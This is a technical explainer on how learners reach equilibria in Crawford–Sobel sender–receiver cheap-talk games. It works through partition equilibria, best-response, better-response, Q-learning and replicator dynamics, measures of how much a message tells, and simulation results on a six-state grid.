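# Learning dynamics in sender–receiver games with partially conflicting interests

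## What is the game, and what does it mean to learn it?

A sender–receiver game is a model of advice. The sender knows something that the receiver does not, and the receiver takes an action that affects them both. Before the receiver acts, the sender may send a message. Economists call the message cheap talk if sending it has no direct effect on either party's payoff, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. Examples include a broker advising a client and a rental platform suggesting nightly prices to its hosts. In such cases, the adviser's interests often differ slightly from the other party's, and the other party knows this.

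The standard model of this situation comes from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). They found that when both players are fully rational, the sender gives true but coarse information, naming a range that contains the fact rather than the fact itself. This result describes an equilibrium, in which each side's behaviour is the best reply to the other's, but it doesn't explain how the two sides came to behave that way. Research on learning drops the demanding assumption of full rationality. One or both sides instead find their behaviour by trial and error, by evolution or by gradient training (the step-by-step adjustment that shapes neural networks), and researchers study whether and where that process ends.

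### The Crawford–Sobel game

In the version that most of this work uses, the state $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender observes $\theta$ and sends a message. The receiver sees the message but not the state, and picks an action $y$. Then both collect their payoffs:

$$U_R = -(y-\theta)^2, \qquad U_S = -(y-\theta-b)^2.$$

The receiver wants the action to equal the state. The sender wants it higher by $b$, the bias, whatever the state is. Both players know $b$ and the payoff formulas. The message appears in neither formula, which is why the game is called cheap talk. Because losses are squared, the receiver's best action is the average of the possible states, weighted by how likely each one is given the message.

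Full revelation cannot last here if $b$ is positive. Suppose that $b = 0.1$, the sender reveals every state, and the receiver believes it. In state 0.5 the receiver plays 0.5, but the sender would prefer 0.6, so it sends the message for state 0.6 instead. The sender has the same incentive in nearly every state, so a rational receiver stops taking the messages at face value.

The sender loses by this too. Under full revelation the sender's loss would be $b^2$, or 0.01, less than in any equilibrium of the game. A sender who could make a binding promise of honesty in advance would do so, but cheap talk offers no way to commit. Li and Zhu (2023), in *On the Price of Transparency*, compared senders who publicly commit to a messaging rule with senders who keep the rule private, and found that commitment never lowers the sender's equilibrium payoff.

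Babbling is the other extreme. The receiver ignores all messages and always plays 0.5, and the sender picks messages at random. The sender can't gain by changing alone because no message affects the receiver's action, and the receiver can't because the messages carry no information. Babbling is therefore an equilibrium for every bias, even $b = 0$, where an honest code would be far better for both.

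In equilibrium, the receiver's beliefs must follow from the sender's behaviour by Bayes' rule, but the rule doesn't apply to a message that the sender never sends. Li and Zhu's definition explicitly lets the receiver believe anything after such a message. This freedom matters more for learners than for rational players. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) studies the same game with a small chance that a random message replaces the one sent. Every message then arrives occasionally, so Bayes' rule applies to all of them. A learner that experiments adds similar noise to its own messages, so how the receiver interprets an "unused" message depends on which sender types happen to send it by accident.

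### Partition equilibria

Crawford and Sobel showed that every equilibrium has the same form. The sender cuts the range of states into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the state. (Their proof contained some incorrect statements, which Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired; the theorem itself stands.)

The intervals follow from one condition. Call the cutoffs $0 = a_0 < a_1 < \dots < a_N = 1$. When the receiver learns that the state lies in interval $i$, the best action is the midpoint, $y_i = (a_{i-1}+a_i)/2$. A sender whose state sits exactly on the cutoff $a_i$ must be indifferent between $y_i$ and $y_{i+1}$; otherwise senders just to one side of the cutoff would switch messages. Indifference means that the sender's ideal action, $a_i + b$, lies halfway between the two. Put in the midpoints and the condition becomes

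$$a_{i+1}-a_i = (a_i-a_{i-1}) + 4b.$$

Each interval is longer than the one below it by $4b$. The sender is always tempted to claim a higher state, and the only thing that holds the temptation in check is that the higher message is vaguer and could push the action too far. Adding up the lengths gives the cutoffs:

$$a_i = \frac{i}{N} + 2bi(i-N).$$

The first interval has length $1/N - 2b(N-1)$. It must be positive, so $N$ intervals are possible only if $2N(N-1)b < 1$.

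With $b = 0.1$, two intervals satisfy the condition (0.4 is less than 1), but three do not (1.2 is greater than 1). The single cutoff is $1/2 - 0.2 = 0.3$, so the sender in effect says "low" for states in [0, 0.3] and "high" for states in [0.3, 1]. The receiver responds to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65. At the cutoff, the sender's ideal action is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both available actions, so the sender is indifferent between them. In state 0.25 the sender's ideal is 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, while in state 0.35 it is 0.45, which is closer to 0.65.

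*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the game as a benchmark for the honesty of language models, gives the average losses under this code in closed form. The receiver loses $\sum_j \ell_j^3/12$, where $\ell_j$ is the length of interval $j$, and the sender loses $b^2$ more. For $b = 0.1$, the receiver's loss is $(0.027 + 0.343)/12$, about 0.031, compared with $1/12$, about 0.083, under babbling. The sender's losses are about 0.041 and 0.093, respectively.

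| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Cutoffs | Receiver's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (babbling) | none | 0.083 |

The table lists only the most informative equilibrium at each bias. There is also one equilibrium for every smaller number of intervals, down to babbling, so at $b = 0.05$ the game has three. Before the sender sees the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, and applied work usually assumes that they play it, although nothing in the definition of equilibrium implies that they will. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, distinguish this multiplicity in the number of intervals from a harmless kind, in which the same intervals are paired with different words. For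 example, if two learners both take "high" to mean the low states and "low" to mean the high ones, they communicate as well as they would with the usual meanings.

### The game with finitely many states

A simple learning program keeps a table with one entry for each state and message, so it cannot handle a continuum of states. Simulations therefore use evenly spaced states and keep the same payoff formulas. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024) uses six states (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), six messages and eleven actions in its main case. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) defines the game for any number of states and lets the receiver choose any action.

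Making the states discrete changes the equilibria slightly, which is easy to overlook when reading simulation results. Let $g$ be the gap between neighbouring states. Under full revelation, a truthful sender gets an action that is $b$ below the sender's ideal. Sending the message for the next state up gives an action that is $g - b$ above it. Telling the truth is at least as good when $b \le g - b$, that is, when the bias is at most half the gap. With six states the gap is 0.2, so full revelation remains an equilibrium up to $b = 0.1$. In the continuous game, any positive bias rules out full revelation because there is always a higher state close enough to imitate.

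Coarse codes also remain equilibria at larger values of $b$ on the grid than on a continuum. With a continuum of states, babbling is the only equilibrium once $b$ reaches 0.25. With six states, the sender can still separate state 0 from all the others, which leads to actions 0 and 0.6. In state 0 the sender would like an action of $b$, and 0 is at least as close to that as 0.6 is as long as $b$ does not exceed 0.3. Condorelli and Furlan accordingly give 0.3 as the point where only babbling remains. A learner can therefore transmit information in equilibrium at $b = 0.28$ on this grid, so its results should be compared with the equilibria of its own grid rather than those of the continuum.

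### The Lewis signalling game

Philosophers and biologists mostly work with a different game. The philosopher David Lewis described a sender who sees the state of the world but can only send signals, and a receiver who sees only the signals but can act. There are a few states, signals and acts, and a table gives the payoffs for each pairing of state and act. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts that Lewis assumed rational players who know all this about each other, and that Brian Skyrms later replaced rational choice with natural selection or simple learning.

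The smallest version of the game has two states, two signals and two acts, and the sender and receiver each earn 1 if the act matches the state and 0 otherwise. Two codes work perfectly, since either signal can stand for either state. Lewis called such a code a signalling system. *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* reports that simple reinforcement learning reaches one of the two with probability 1 when the states are equally likely.

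That result requires common interests. If the receiver's payoffs stay the same but the sender earns 1 whenever the receiver takes act 1, the sender would send any signal that made act 1 more likely, whatever the state. Such a signal would tell the receiver nothing, so no equilibrium carries information. Partial conflict lies between these two payoff tables. It can take many forms in a Lewis game, because the players' payoffs may differ in any entry of the table, whereas the Crawford–Sobel game has a single parameter for conflict, $b$. However, acts in a Lewis game need not lie on a line, so it may be meaningless to call an act "slightly too high", and then nothing in the game corresponds to an interval.

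### Three ways to adjust

"Learning" refers to several different processes in this literature. Three recur, and they differ most in how much the learner has to know.

Under best-response dynamics, each side looks at what the other side did in the last round and switches to the best reply. In the Crawford–Sobel game with $N$ ordered messages, the equations that Gordon and colleagues use are, in the notation above,

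$$a_i^{k+1} = \frac{y_i^k + y_{i+1}^k}{2} - b, \qquad y_i^{k+1} = \frac{a_{i-1}^k + a_i^k}{2},$$

where $k$ counts rounds and any cutoff that would fall below 0 stays at 0. Take $b = 0.1$ and two messages, and start from a cutoff of 0.5 with actions 0.25 and 0.75. The sender moves the cutoff to 0.4, the receiver answers with 0.2 and 0.7, the sender moves to 0.35, and the distance to 0.3 keeps halving. (Whether repeated best response always finds the most informative equilibrium takes a longer argument.) To adjust like this, each side must know its own payoff formula and the other side's current rule, and the receiver must also know how likely each state is.

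Q-learning needs much less. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(s,c)$ of what choice $c$ pays in situation $s$. For the sender the situation is the state and the choice is a message; for the receiver the situation is the message and the choice is an action. After receiving a payoff $r$, the learner moves the one estimate that it has just tested:

$$Q(s,c) \leftarrow Q(s,c) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(s,c)\,].$$

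The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step; at $\alpha = 0.1$, Condorelli and Furlan's main setting, the estimate moves a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. The softmax rule then turns estimates into choices:

$$P(c \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c'} e^{Q(s,c')/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose a sender has two messages with estimates of −0.04 and −0.09. The sender chooses the message with the higher estimate 62% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, and over 99% of the time at 0.01. Experiments usually start with a high temperature and lower it over time, so that exploration fades. The learner's only inputs are its current situation, its available choices and the payoff it just received. It does not need to be told that there is another player.

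A learner that treats the other player as part of its environment faces a fixed decision problem while that player keeps the same strategy, but not once that player starts learning too (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*). Theorems about a single Q-learner therefore do not carry over to two Q-learners playing each other.

Papers also differ in who learns. Condorelli and Furlan give both sides the rule above. Calvano and colleagues give it only to the sender and add a small chance that the sender chooses a completely random message. Their receiver always knows the sender's current probabilities and plays the exact average state given each message, but doesn't know whether a given message was an experiment. Their sender does not anticipate that switching to a different message in one state will change how the receiver reads that message in all the other states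 that use it.

Replicator dynamics describes a population in which nobody needs to learn anything. Let $x_i$ be the share of senders who follow strategy $i$, $f_i$ the average payoff of that strategy against the current receivers, and $\bar f$ the average payoff among all senders. Then

$$\dot x_i = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f),$$

with a matching equation for the receivers. Strategies that pay more than average spread, through reproduction or because others copy them. An individual needs no knowledge, though under the imitation reading people must at least see who is doing well.

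*Maynard Smith revisited* stresses that the replicator equation requires the modeller to list the strategies beforehand, and that no new ones arise. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. The list also grows quickly with the number of states and messages. A sender with six of each has $6^6 = 46{,}656$ pure codes, which helps to explain why evolutionary work keeps to Lewis games or very small grids. *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015), for instance, reduces the Crawford–Sobel game to three states, where a sender has 27 codes, and replaces the replicator equation with a random process in finite populations.

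### How to measure what a message tells

To say that learners "communicate" one needs a number, and two are in use. Condorelli and Furlan report normalised mutual information,

$$I = \frac{H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid m)}{H(\theta)},$$

where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and $H(\theta \mid m)$ is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after the message. The result is 0 when messages are independent of the state and 1 when they reveal it. Calvano and colleagues prefer a measure based on payoffs:

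$$U = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta) - E\big[(\theta - E[\theta \mid m])^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}.$$

This is the share of the receiver's babbling loss that the messages remove if the receiver interprets them correctly. It is 0.63 for the two-interval code at $b = 0.1$ in the continuous game.

Normalised mutual information can stay the same while the payoff measure falls to 0. In the six-state game, if the sender uses one message for states 0 and 0.2 and another for the remaining four, mutual information is 0.36 and the payoff measure is 0.69. The sender could instead use one message for the two extremes, 0 and 1, and another for the four states in the middle, as in an example that Calvano and colleagues give for the general case. Mutual information is still 0.36, because the groups are the same size as before. But the average state behind either message is now 0.5, so the receiver plays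 0.5 regardless. The information in the messages is useless to the receiver, and the payoff measure is 0.

Mutual information also gives every state equal weight and ignores distance, so confusing 0 with 0.2 counts as much as confusing 0 with 1. The payoff measure seems better for judging whether advice helps anyone, but it assumes that the receiver is up to date with the code. A receiver who is still learning may do worse than $U$ suggests. If the code keeps changing, the receiver may even do worse than by ignoring it, which raises the question of deception.

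### Where learning could end

One possible outcome of learning is a stable partition. Apart from any remaining exploration, the learners settle on intervals like [0, 0.3] and [0.3, 1], and each message keeps a fixed, coarse meaning. Condorelli and Furlan report outcomes of this kind when both sides are Q-learners.

Another possible outcome is babbling, which is an equilibrium at every bias. An untrained pair starts close to it, because the sender's messages are nearly random and the receiver has no reason to act on them. Learning might therefore never move the pair away from babbling.

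Behaviour might also never settle. The sender exaggerates, the receiver discounts the exaggeration, the sender finds another message that now yields a higher payoff, and the meanings keep shifting. Calvano and colleagues argue that this must happen when a Q-learning sender with an upward bias faces a receiver who always replies optimally. In their simulations, the shifting code transmits more useful information than any of the partitions.

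## Does repeated best response lead to the most informative equilibrium?

In the standard Crawford–Sobel game, repeated best response leads to the most informative equilibrium from any starting point, provided that the messages have a fixed order and the receiver interprets unused messages in one particular way. Gordon and colleagues proved this, and their theorem is the strongest theoretical reason to expect learners to reach the equilibrium that applied work usually assumes. But the result depends heavily on these two conditions, and players who learn by trial and error may not satisfy either.

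### The dynamics by hand

Take two messages again, and let the receiver reply first in each update. The two best replies then combine into a single rule for the cutoff $a$:

$$a' = \frac{a}{2} + \frac14 - b.$$

This is the rule that took a cutoff of 0.5 to 0.4, 0.35 and on towards 0.3 when $b = 0.1$. It halves the distance to 0.3 from anywhere, so the starting point doesn't matter. A cutoff of 1 moves to 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875, and a cutoff of 0 moves to 0.15, 0.225 and 0.2625. (In Gordon and colleagues' equations both sides move at once. If the receiver starts from a best reply, the cutoffs are the same but change only every second round.)

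At a cutoff of 0, the sender uses the higher message in every state. This is babbling, yet the process moves away from it because the receiver attributes the unused lower message to state 0 and would answer it with action 0, while answering the higher message with 0.5. In state 0 the sender's ideal action is 0.1, so the sender switches to the lower message, as it does in every state below 0.15.

With three messages there are two cutoffs, and the update becomes

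$$a_1' = \frac{2a_1 + a_2}{4} - b, \qquad a_2' = \frac{a_1 + 2a_2 + 1}{4} - b.$$

No three-interval equilibrium exists at $b = 0.1$, so something has to give. Starting from three equal intervals, the cutoffs move as follows.

| Update | Lower cutoff | Upper cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 0.233 | 0.567 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.435 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.393 |
| 5 | 0.028 | 0.362 |
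| 6 | 0.005 | 0.338 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.320 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.310 |

The sender's bias pushes both cutoffs down. The middle interval loses states to the top interval and gains states from the bottom one, but the bottom interval has no states below it to gain. At the seventh update, the formula puts the lower cutoff below 0, so the bottom interval disappears. The upper cutoff then converges to 0.3 under the two-message rule.

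Suppose the three messages are "low", "medium" and "high". The sender ends up saying "medium" for states below 0.3 and "high" for the rest, and never says "low". The receiver understands these inflated messages correctly. Gordon and colleagues show that, under an upward bias, only the highest messages stay in use whenever there are more messages than the most informative equilibrium needs.

The players also need enough messages. At $b = 0.05$ the game has a three-interval equilibrium, but players with only two messages can reach at most the two-interval one, and their cutoff converges to 0.4.

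### Why the starting point does not matter

The general theorem allows other payoff formulas and distributions of the state, as long as a regularity condition from Crawford and Sobel's paper holds. Given a first cutoff $a_1$, the sender's indifference condition generates the later cutoffs one by one. The regularity condition holds if raising $a_1$ always raises every later cutoff. In the uniform-quadratic game, the later cutoffs are $a_i = i\,a_1 + 2b\,i(i-1)$, which rise with $a_1$.

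The proof traps every possible path between two extreme ones. One starts with all the movable cutoffs and all the actions at 0, the other with all of them at 1. Higher actions lead the sender to raise its cutoffs, and higher cutoffs lead the receiver to raise its actions. The low path can therefore only rise and the high path can only fall, so both converge, and each limit is an equilibrium. Any other path starts between the two and stays between them in every round. (When several messages lead to the same action the sender has many best replies, and the proof picks the extreme ones for the two bounding paths.)

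It remains to show that the two limits coincide. In either limit, no two messages lead to the same positive action, because the upward bias stops any interval with a positive action from shrinking to nothing. If there are at least as many messages as intervals in the most informative equilibrium, then either every message is used and the equilibrium has the maximum number of intervals, or some message would lead to action 0 and the sender does not use it even in state 0. Both cases meet a criterion that Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel proposed in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (2008), and under the regularity condition only one equilibrium meets it.

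### No incentive to separate

Chen, Kartik and Sobel's "no incentive to separate" criterion rules out an equilibrium if the sender in state 0 would rather have the receiver know the state than accept the equilibrium action. The criterion uses state 0 because a sender with an upward bias never wants the receiver to think the state is lower than it is, so a claim to be in state 0 is believable in a way that other claims are not.

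In the uniform-quadratic game the criterion takes one line to apply. In state 0 the sender's ideal action is $b$, and being identified leads to action 0, which is $b$ away. If the first interval has length $\ell_1$, the equilibrium action is $\ell_1/2$. This is at least as good for the sender when $\ell_1 \le 4b$. Substituting $\ell_1 = 1/N - 2b(N-1)$ gives

$$2N(N+1)b \ge 1,$$

which is exactly the condition for $N+1$ intervals to be impossible. So the criterion does pick the same equilibrium as the learning process. At $b = 0.1$, babbling gives the sender in state 0 an action of 0.5 and fails, while the two-interval equilibrium gives 0.15 and passes.

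Repeated best response agrees with the criterion because both depend on whether the sender in state 0 prefers action 0 to the current lowest action. If an interval of zero length is added at the bottom of an equilibrium partition and the players update, the interval grows when the sender has this preference and vanishes otherwise. An equilibrium fails the criterion when the sender has this preference, so play can move away from it. At $b = 0.05$, for example, adding the interval to the two-interval partition gives cutoffs of 0 and 0.4. They move to 0.05 and 0.4, then to 0.075 and 0.4125, and eventually to the three-interval equilibrium at 0.133 and 0.467.

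Work outside learning theory also supports the criterion. Chen studied a version of the game in which the sender is sometimes simply honest and the receiver sometimes takes messages literally, and Kartik studied one in which lying lowers the sender's payoff. As Gordon and colleagues recount, when these disturbances shrink towards zero, the equilibria in ordered strategies approach one that meets the criterion, again with inflated messages.

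### The same answer from reasoning alone

Gordon and colleagues also reach the most informative equilibrium without learning. Players repeatedly discard any strategy for which another available strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. With two messages at $b = 0.1$, the receiver can discard any reply to the higher message below 0.5, since that message covers the states from the cutoff up to 1, and their average is at least 0.5. It can likewise discard any reply to the lower message above 0.5. Knowing this, the sender can discard every cutoff below 0.15 or above 0.65. The receiver can then narrow its replies to between 0.075 and 0.325 for the lower message and between 0.575 and 0.825 for the higher one, which confines the cutoff to between 0.225 and 0.475. These bounds on the cutoff match the cutoffs that the learning process produced when it started from 0 and 1.

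This shows that the outcome doesn't depend on one particular updating formula, but it isn't independent evidence about learners, because both results follow from the same inequalities. In some games, the result depends on the order in which players discard strategies. Gordon and colleagues prove that it doesn't here for one technical version of the procedure, but they only conjecture the same for ordinary weak dominance.

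### What a fixed order assumes

The theorem restricts players to monotonic strategies. The messages have an order that both players know, the sender never uses a lower message for a higher state, and the receiver never answers a higher message with a lower action. This restriction rules out no equilibrium outcome, since the players can always label the intervals of a partition in ascending order. For messages in use, the sender's best reply is monotonic if the receiver's actions rise with the messages, and the receiver's best reply is monotonic if the sender's strategy is.

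The restriction removes the problem of agreeing on an order. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with the two-state Lewis game of pure common interest. If either message may stand for either state, discarding dominated strategies eliminates nothing, and the players may remain in an equilibrium where both mix the two codes at random and communicate nothing. Once the reversed code is unavailable, the truthful code dominates. Two untrained learning programs start without a shared order and have to create one.

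The assumption about unused messages seems to me the stronger one for learners. The receiver must still attribute a message that nobody sends to some state that fits the order. If "low" and "high" are in use with a cutoff of 0.5 and "medium" is not, the receiver must treat "medium" as coming from state 0.5. The receiver revises its reply to "medium" every round without ever hearing it, and the sender knows that reply without ever trying the message. If the sender instead sent an unused message by accident equally often in every state, the receiver would answer it with 0.5. In the two-interval equilibrium at $b = 0.1$, the sender in state 0.4 would want exactly that action, so exploration can make a stable code unstable.

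*Iteratively Stable Cheap Talk* (Gordon, 2011), an earlier paper, does not make this assumption. It tracks only the intervals and ignores the messages. In its model, an update can remove an interval but never add one, so babbling persists, and at $b = 0.05$ players who start with two intervals keep two. Only the equilibrium with the most intervals is stable, in the sense that play returns to it after any small disturbance, including the appearance of a tiny new interval at either end. Players in a less informative equilibrium need such a disturbance to leave it, and whether simple learners or evolving populations would experience one is a separate question.

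### When the bias varies with the state

The dynamics can fail to converge to a single outcome if the sender's bias depends on the state. Gordon and colleagues construct an example in which the bias is always upward but falls from about 0.07 in state 0 to 0.02 in state 0.08, then rises to about 0.15. One equilibrium has two intervals with a cutoff near 0.21, and another has three, with cutoffs near 0.08 and 0.25. In both, the sender in state 0 has no incentive to separate. If players start in the two-interval equilibrium, and the receiver responds to the unused lowest message with action 0, they stay there and never reach the three-interval equilibrium. The paper cites a result by Wojciech Olszewski that the dynamics still converge from every starting point in such games, but the equilibrium they reach may depend on where they start.

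The answer for the standard game also depends partly on the sender's constant upward bias. Gordon's 2011 paper covers senders who want more moderate actions than the receiver does, meaning higher actions in low states and lower actions in high states. When the number of intervals is bounded, a stable equilibrium has either the maximum number or one fewer, and always one fewer in games that are symmetric around the middle state. If the sender instead wants more extreme actions at both ends, there are equilibria with any number of intervals, but none with finitely many is stable.

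### Better replies instead of best replies

A more recent theorem, from Semirat and Forges (2025) in *Converging Better Response Dynamics in Sender-Receiver Games*, requires the sender only to improve its payoff at each step, not to maximize it. The game has finitely many states, and the receiver can choose any action in an interval of real numbers. The process starts from full revelation. As long as the sender would gain by switching messages in some state, one such state is chosen at random, and the sender switches to a better message in that state. The receiver then replies optimally.

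The six-state grid with $b = 0.12$ is a small example. Under full revelation, the sender in every state except 1 would like to pass for the next state up. Suppose that state 0.8 joins 1, then 0.4 joins 0.6, and then 0 joins 0.2. The receiver now plays 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three pairs. In state 0.6 the sender's ideal action is 0.72, which is closer to 0.9 than to 0.5, so 0.6 moves to the top group. That leaves 0.4 by itself with action 0.4, and 0.2 moves up to join it. The groups are now {0}, {0.2, 0.4} and {0.6, 0.8, 1}, and the sender does not want to switch in any state.

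In *Forward-neologism-proof equilibrium and better response dynamics*, Sémirat and Forges (2023) prove that every run ends at the same partition, whichever states move first, and that no equilibrium partition has more groups. The payoff conditions are fairly mild. Each player's payoff must be strictly concave with a single peak, higher states must make higher actions more attractive, and the sender's bias must be upward. With evenly likely states, quadratic losses and a constant upward bias, both players prefer this partition to every other equilibrium partition before the sender learns the state.

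The theorem's weak point is its assumption that play starts from full revelation. This may suit a sender who begins by being honest and gradually discovers the advantage of exaggerating. But it poorly describes an untrained pair whose messages are random, and the theorem doesn't imply that such a pair would begin to communicate. The receiver also has to know the sender's current code exactly at every step, as in Gordon and colleagues' dynamics.

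For learners that adjust their probabilities gradually, the known guarantees hold only near an equilibrium. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) prove that two families of gradient-type methods converge to a fully separating equilibrium if they start close enough to it and it is strict, meaning that either side would do worse by changing its strategy. Their theorem covers general signalling games with equal numbers of states, messages and actions. In a cheap-talk game of that size, it can apply to full revelation when the bias is less than half the gap between states. It can't apply to a coarse partition, because some messages are then either unused or synonymous with others. The evidence that learners who don't know the other side's rule converge to the coarse codes Crawford and Sobel predicted therefore comes from simulations.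 In Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, the informativeness at intermediate biases matches either the best equilibrium or the second best.

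## Do two independent reinforcement learners reach the partition equilibria?

In simulations on a small grid, two independent learners nearly always reach a partition equilibrium, though not always the most informative one. Condorelli and Furlan simulated two Q-learners playing the discrete Crawford–Sobel game against each other from scratch, because nobody can yet work out mathematically where two such learners end up. The convergence theorems they cite for reinforcement learners cover only players with the same interests.

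### The design

The main game has six states, six messages and eleven actions (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1). This set of actions ensures that the receiver always has the exact best reply to a partition, because the average of any run of neighbouring states is a multiple of 0.1. The sender's table has 36 entries, one for each state-message pair, and the receiver's has 66.

Condorelli and Furlan simulated 101 values of the bias between 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each. Both learners use the softmax rule with a learning rate of 0.1. The temperature starts at 0.1 and shrinks towards zero by a fixed percentage each round. At the middle of the three decay rates they tried, 0.000005, it halves about every 139,000 rounds. A run stops once both players' choice probabilities have moved by less than 0.1% for 10,000 rounds in a row, or after 10 million rounds.

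The learners are memoryless. Neither can condition its choice on earlier rounds, so neither can punish a lie or build a reputation. Condorelli and Furlan chose this because they wanted to model a language that emerges in a large population of strangers rather than a private arrangement between two partners.

### One round by hand

Suppose $b = 0.12$ and the state is 0.4. Early in a run, the sender's estimates for the six messages in this state might be −0.20, −0.10, −0.05, −0.06, −0.15 and −0.20. At a temperature of 0.1, the sender chooses the third message, which has the highest estimate, with a probability of only 30%, and the fourth with a probability of 27%.

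Say the sender happens to choose the fourth message and the receiver answers with 0.7. The sender wanted 0.52 and the receiver wanted 0.4, so the payoffs are

$$r_S = -(0.7-0.52)^2 = -0.0324, \qquad r_R = -(0.7-0.4)^2 = -0.09.$$

Each learner now changes one entry. The sender's estimate for the fourth message in state 0.4 moves from −0.06 to

$$-0.06 + 0.1\,(-0.0324 + 0.06) \approx -0.057.$$

If the receiver's estimate for action 0.7 after the fourth message was −0.04, it moves to −0.045. The other 100 entries don't change.

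After this round, the sender values the fourth message more in state 0.4, and the receiver values the high action less after that message. Over many rounds, the conflict of interest leads the sender to drift towards messages that get higher actions, and the receiver to lower its replies to messages that the sender has started using in low states.

### Which equilibria the grid allows

To judge where the learners end up, we need to know the possible equilibria. On a continuum, comparing the sender's two nearest actions shows that each interval must be exactly $4b$ longer than the one below it. On the six-state grid, the same comparison requires only that each group contain between $20b - 2$ and $20b + 2$ more states than the group below it. This leeway is why the grid has more equilibria than the continuum.

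The table lists the partitions that matter most for the results. Their losses and mutual information follow directly from the group sizes.

| Groups of states | Equilibrium when $b$ is | Receiver's average loss | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six single states | at most 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| {0}, {0.2, 0.4}, {0.6, 0.8, 1} | at most 0.15 | 0.017 | 0.56 |
| {0, 0.2}, {0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | at most 0.2 | 0.037 | 0.36 |
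| {0}, {0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} | between 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.25 |
| All six together (babbling) | anything | 0.117 | 0 |

The game has many other partition equilibria at low biases. By the same rule, it has 21 in total at $b = 0.025$ and ten at $b = 0.075$.

### Where play ends up

When the bias is above 0.3, the game has only one equilibrium. At every lower bias, the learners transmit substantial information, though less as the bias grows.

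When the bias is between 0.1 and 0.3, play reaches either the best equilibrium or the second-best. The learners typically use the best one in the lower part of the range of biases where it exists, and the second-best in the upper part. The second-best becomes the best when the bias rises a little further.

When the bias is below 0.1, the learners do worse than the theory allows. Full revelation is an equilibrium up to 0.1, but Condorelli and Furlan found that the learners play it only when the bias is nearly zero. As the bias rises, their code gets coarser in steps. At about 0.05 they already use the three-group code in the second row of the table, which becomes the best available only when the bias passes 0.1.

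The likely reason is that the sender loses little by exaggerating. Under full revelation, claiming the next state up instead of the true one lowers the sender's payoff by $0.04 - 0.4b$, which is 0.02 at $b = 0.05$. In the three-group code at the same bias, the smallest loss from sending the wrong message is 0.06. A learner's estimates fluctuate while both sides experiment, so it will misjudge which message is better far more often when the gap is 0.02 than when it is 0.06.

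### Why play drops to the second-best equilibrium

Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the drop comes when the sender is nearly indifferent between the two equilibria. They point out that the sender's average payoff changes more smoothly with the bias than the receiver's.

If this is a claim about average payoffs, it can't be right for squared losses. In any equilibrium the sender's average loss is the receiver's plus $b^2$, so the difference in average loss between two given partitions is the same for both players and at every bias. The three-group code's average loss is 0.02 lower than that of {0, 0.2}, {0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1} for both players, whether $b$ is 0.11 or 0.14. The sender's curve probably looks smoother only because the $b^2$ term, which reaches 0.25 at the top of the range, is large enough to hide a step of 0.02.

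The explanation does work for single states. In the three-group code, a sender in state 0 gets action 0 from its own message and would get action 0.3 from the middle one. Its own message is better by $0.09 - 0.6b$, which falls from 0.024 at $b = 0.11$ to 0.006 at $b = 0.14$ and zero at $b = 0.15$.

At $b = 0.14$, the sender in state 0 expects −0.0196 from its own message and −0.0256 from the middle one, a margin of only 0.006. A single experiment by the receiver can reverse this ranking. If the receiver answers the sender's own message with 0.5, the sender receives −0.1296 and lowers its estimate for that message to −0.0306, so the middle message now looks better. At $b = 0.11$, the same experiment would leave the ranking unchanged.

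If the sender keeps using the middle message long enough for the receiver to adjust, the code shrinks from three messages to two. The middle message now covers 0, 0.2 and 0.4, so the receiver lowers its reply to 0.2. In state 0.4 the sender wants 0.54, which is closer to the top group's 0.8 than to 0.2, so it switches to the top message. The receiver then settles on 0.1 and 0.7 for the two remaining groups. The players are now in the second-best equilibrium and have little reason to leave. The abandoned message may still lead to action 0, but in state 0 the sender wants 0.14 and prefers the 0.1 it already gets.

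This sequence is an illustration, and the paper does not trace individual runs this way. It fits the paper's finding that more exploration brings play closer to the best equilibrium, if longer exploration gives the learners more chances to correct such accidents.

### How close to equilibrium is it?

The stopping rule detects only that behaviour has stopped changing, not that it has reached an equilibrium. A falling temperature pushes behaviour towards a fixed rule whether or not the rule is any good, so Condorelli and Furlan also calculated how much each player could gain by switching to an exact best reply. On average the gain is at most about 0.00085, which is less than 1% of the 0.117 by which babbling lowers the receiver's payoff.

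Averages of this kind are least informative near the biases at which an equilibrium disappears, because mistakes cause almost no loss there. At $b = 0.09$, a sender who always exaggerates in one of the six states while the receiver takes the messages at face value loses 0.004 in that state. The average loss over all six states is 0.0007, so small that this behavior would look like equilibrium play.

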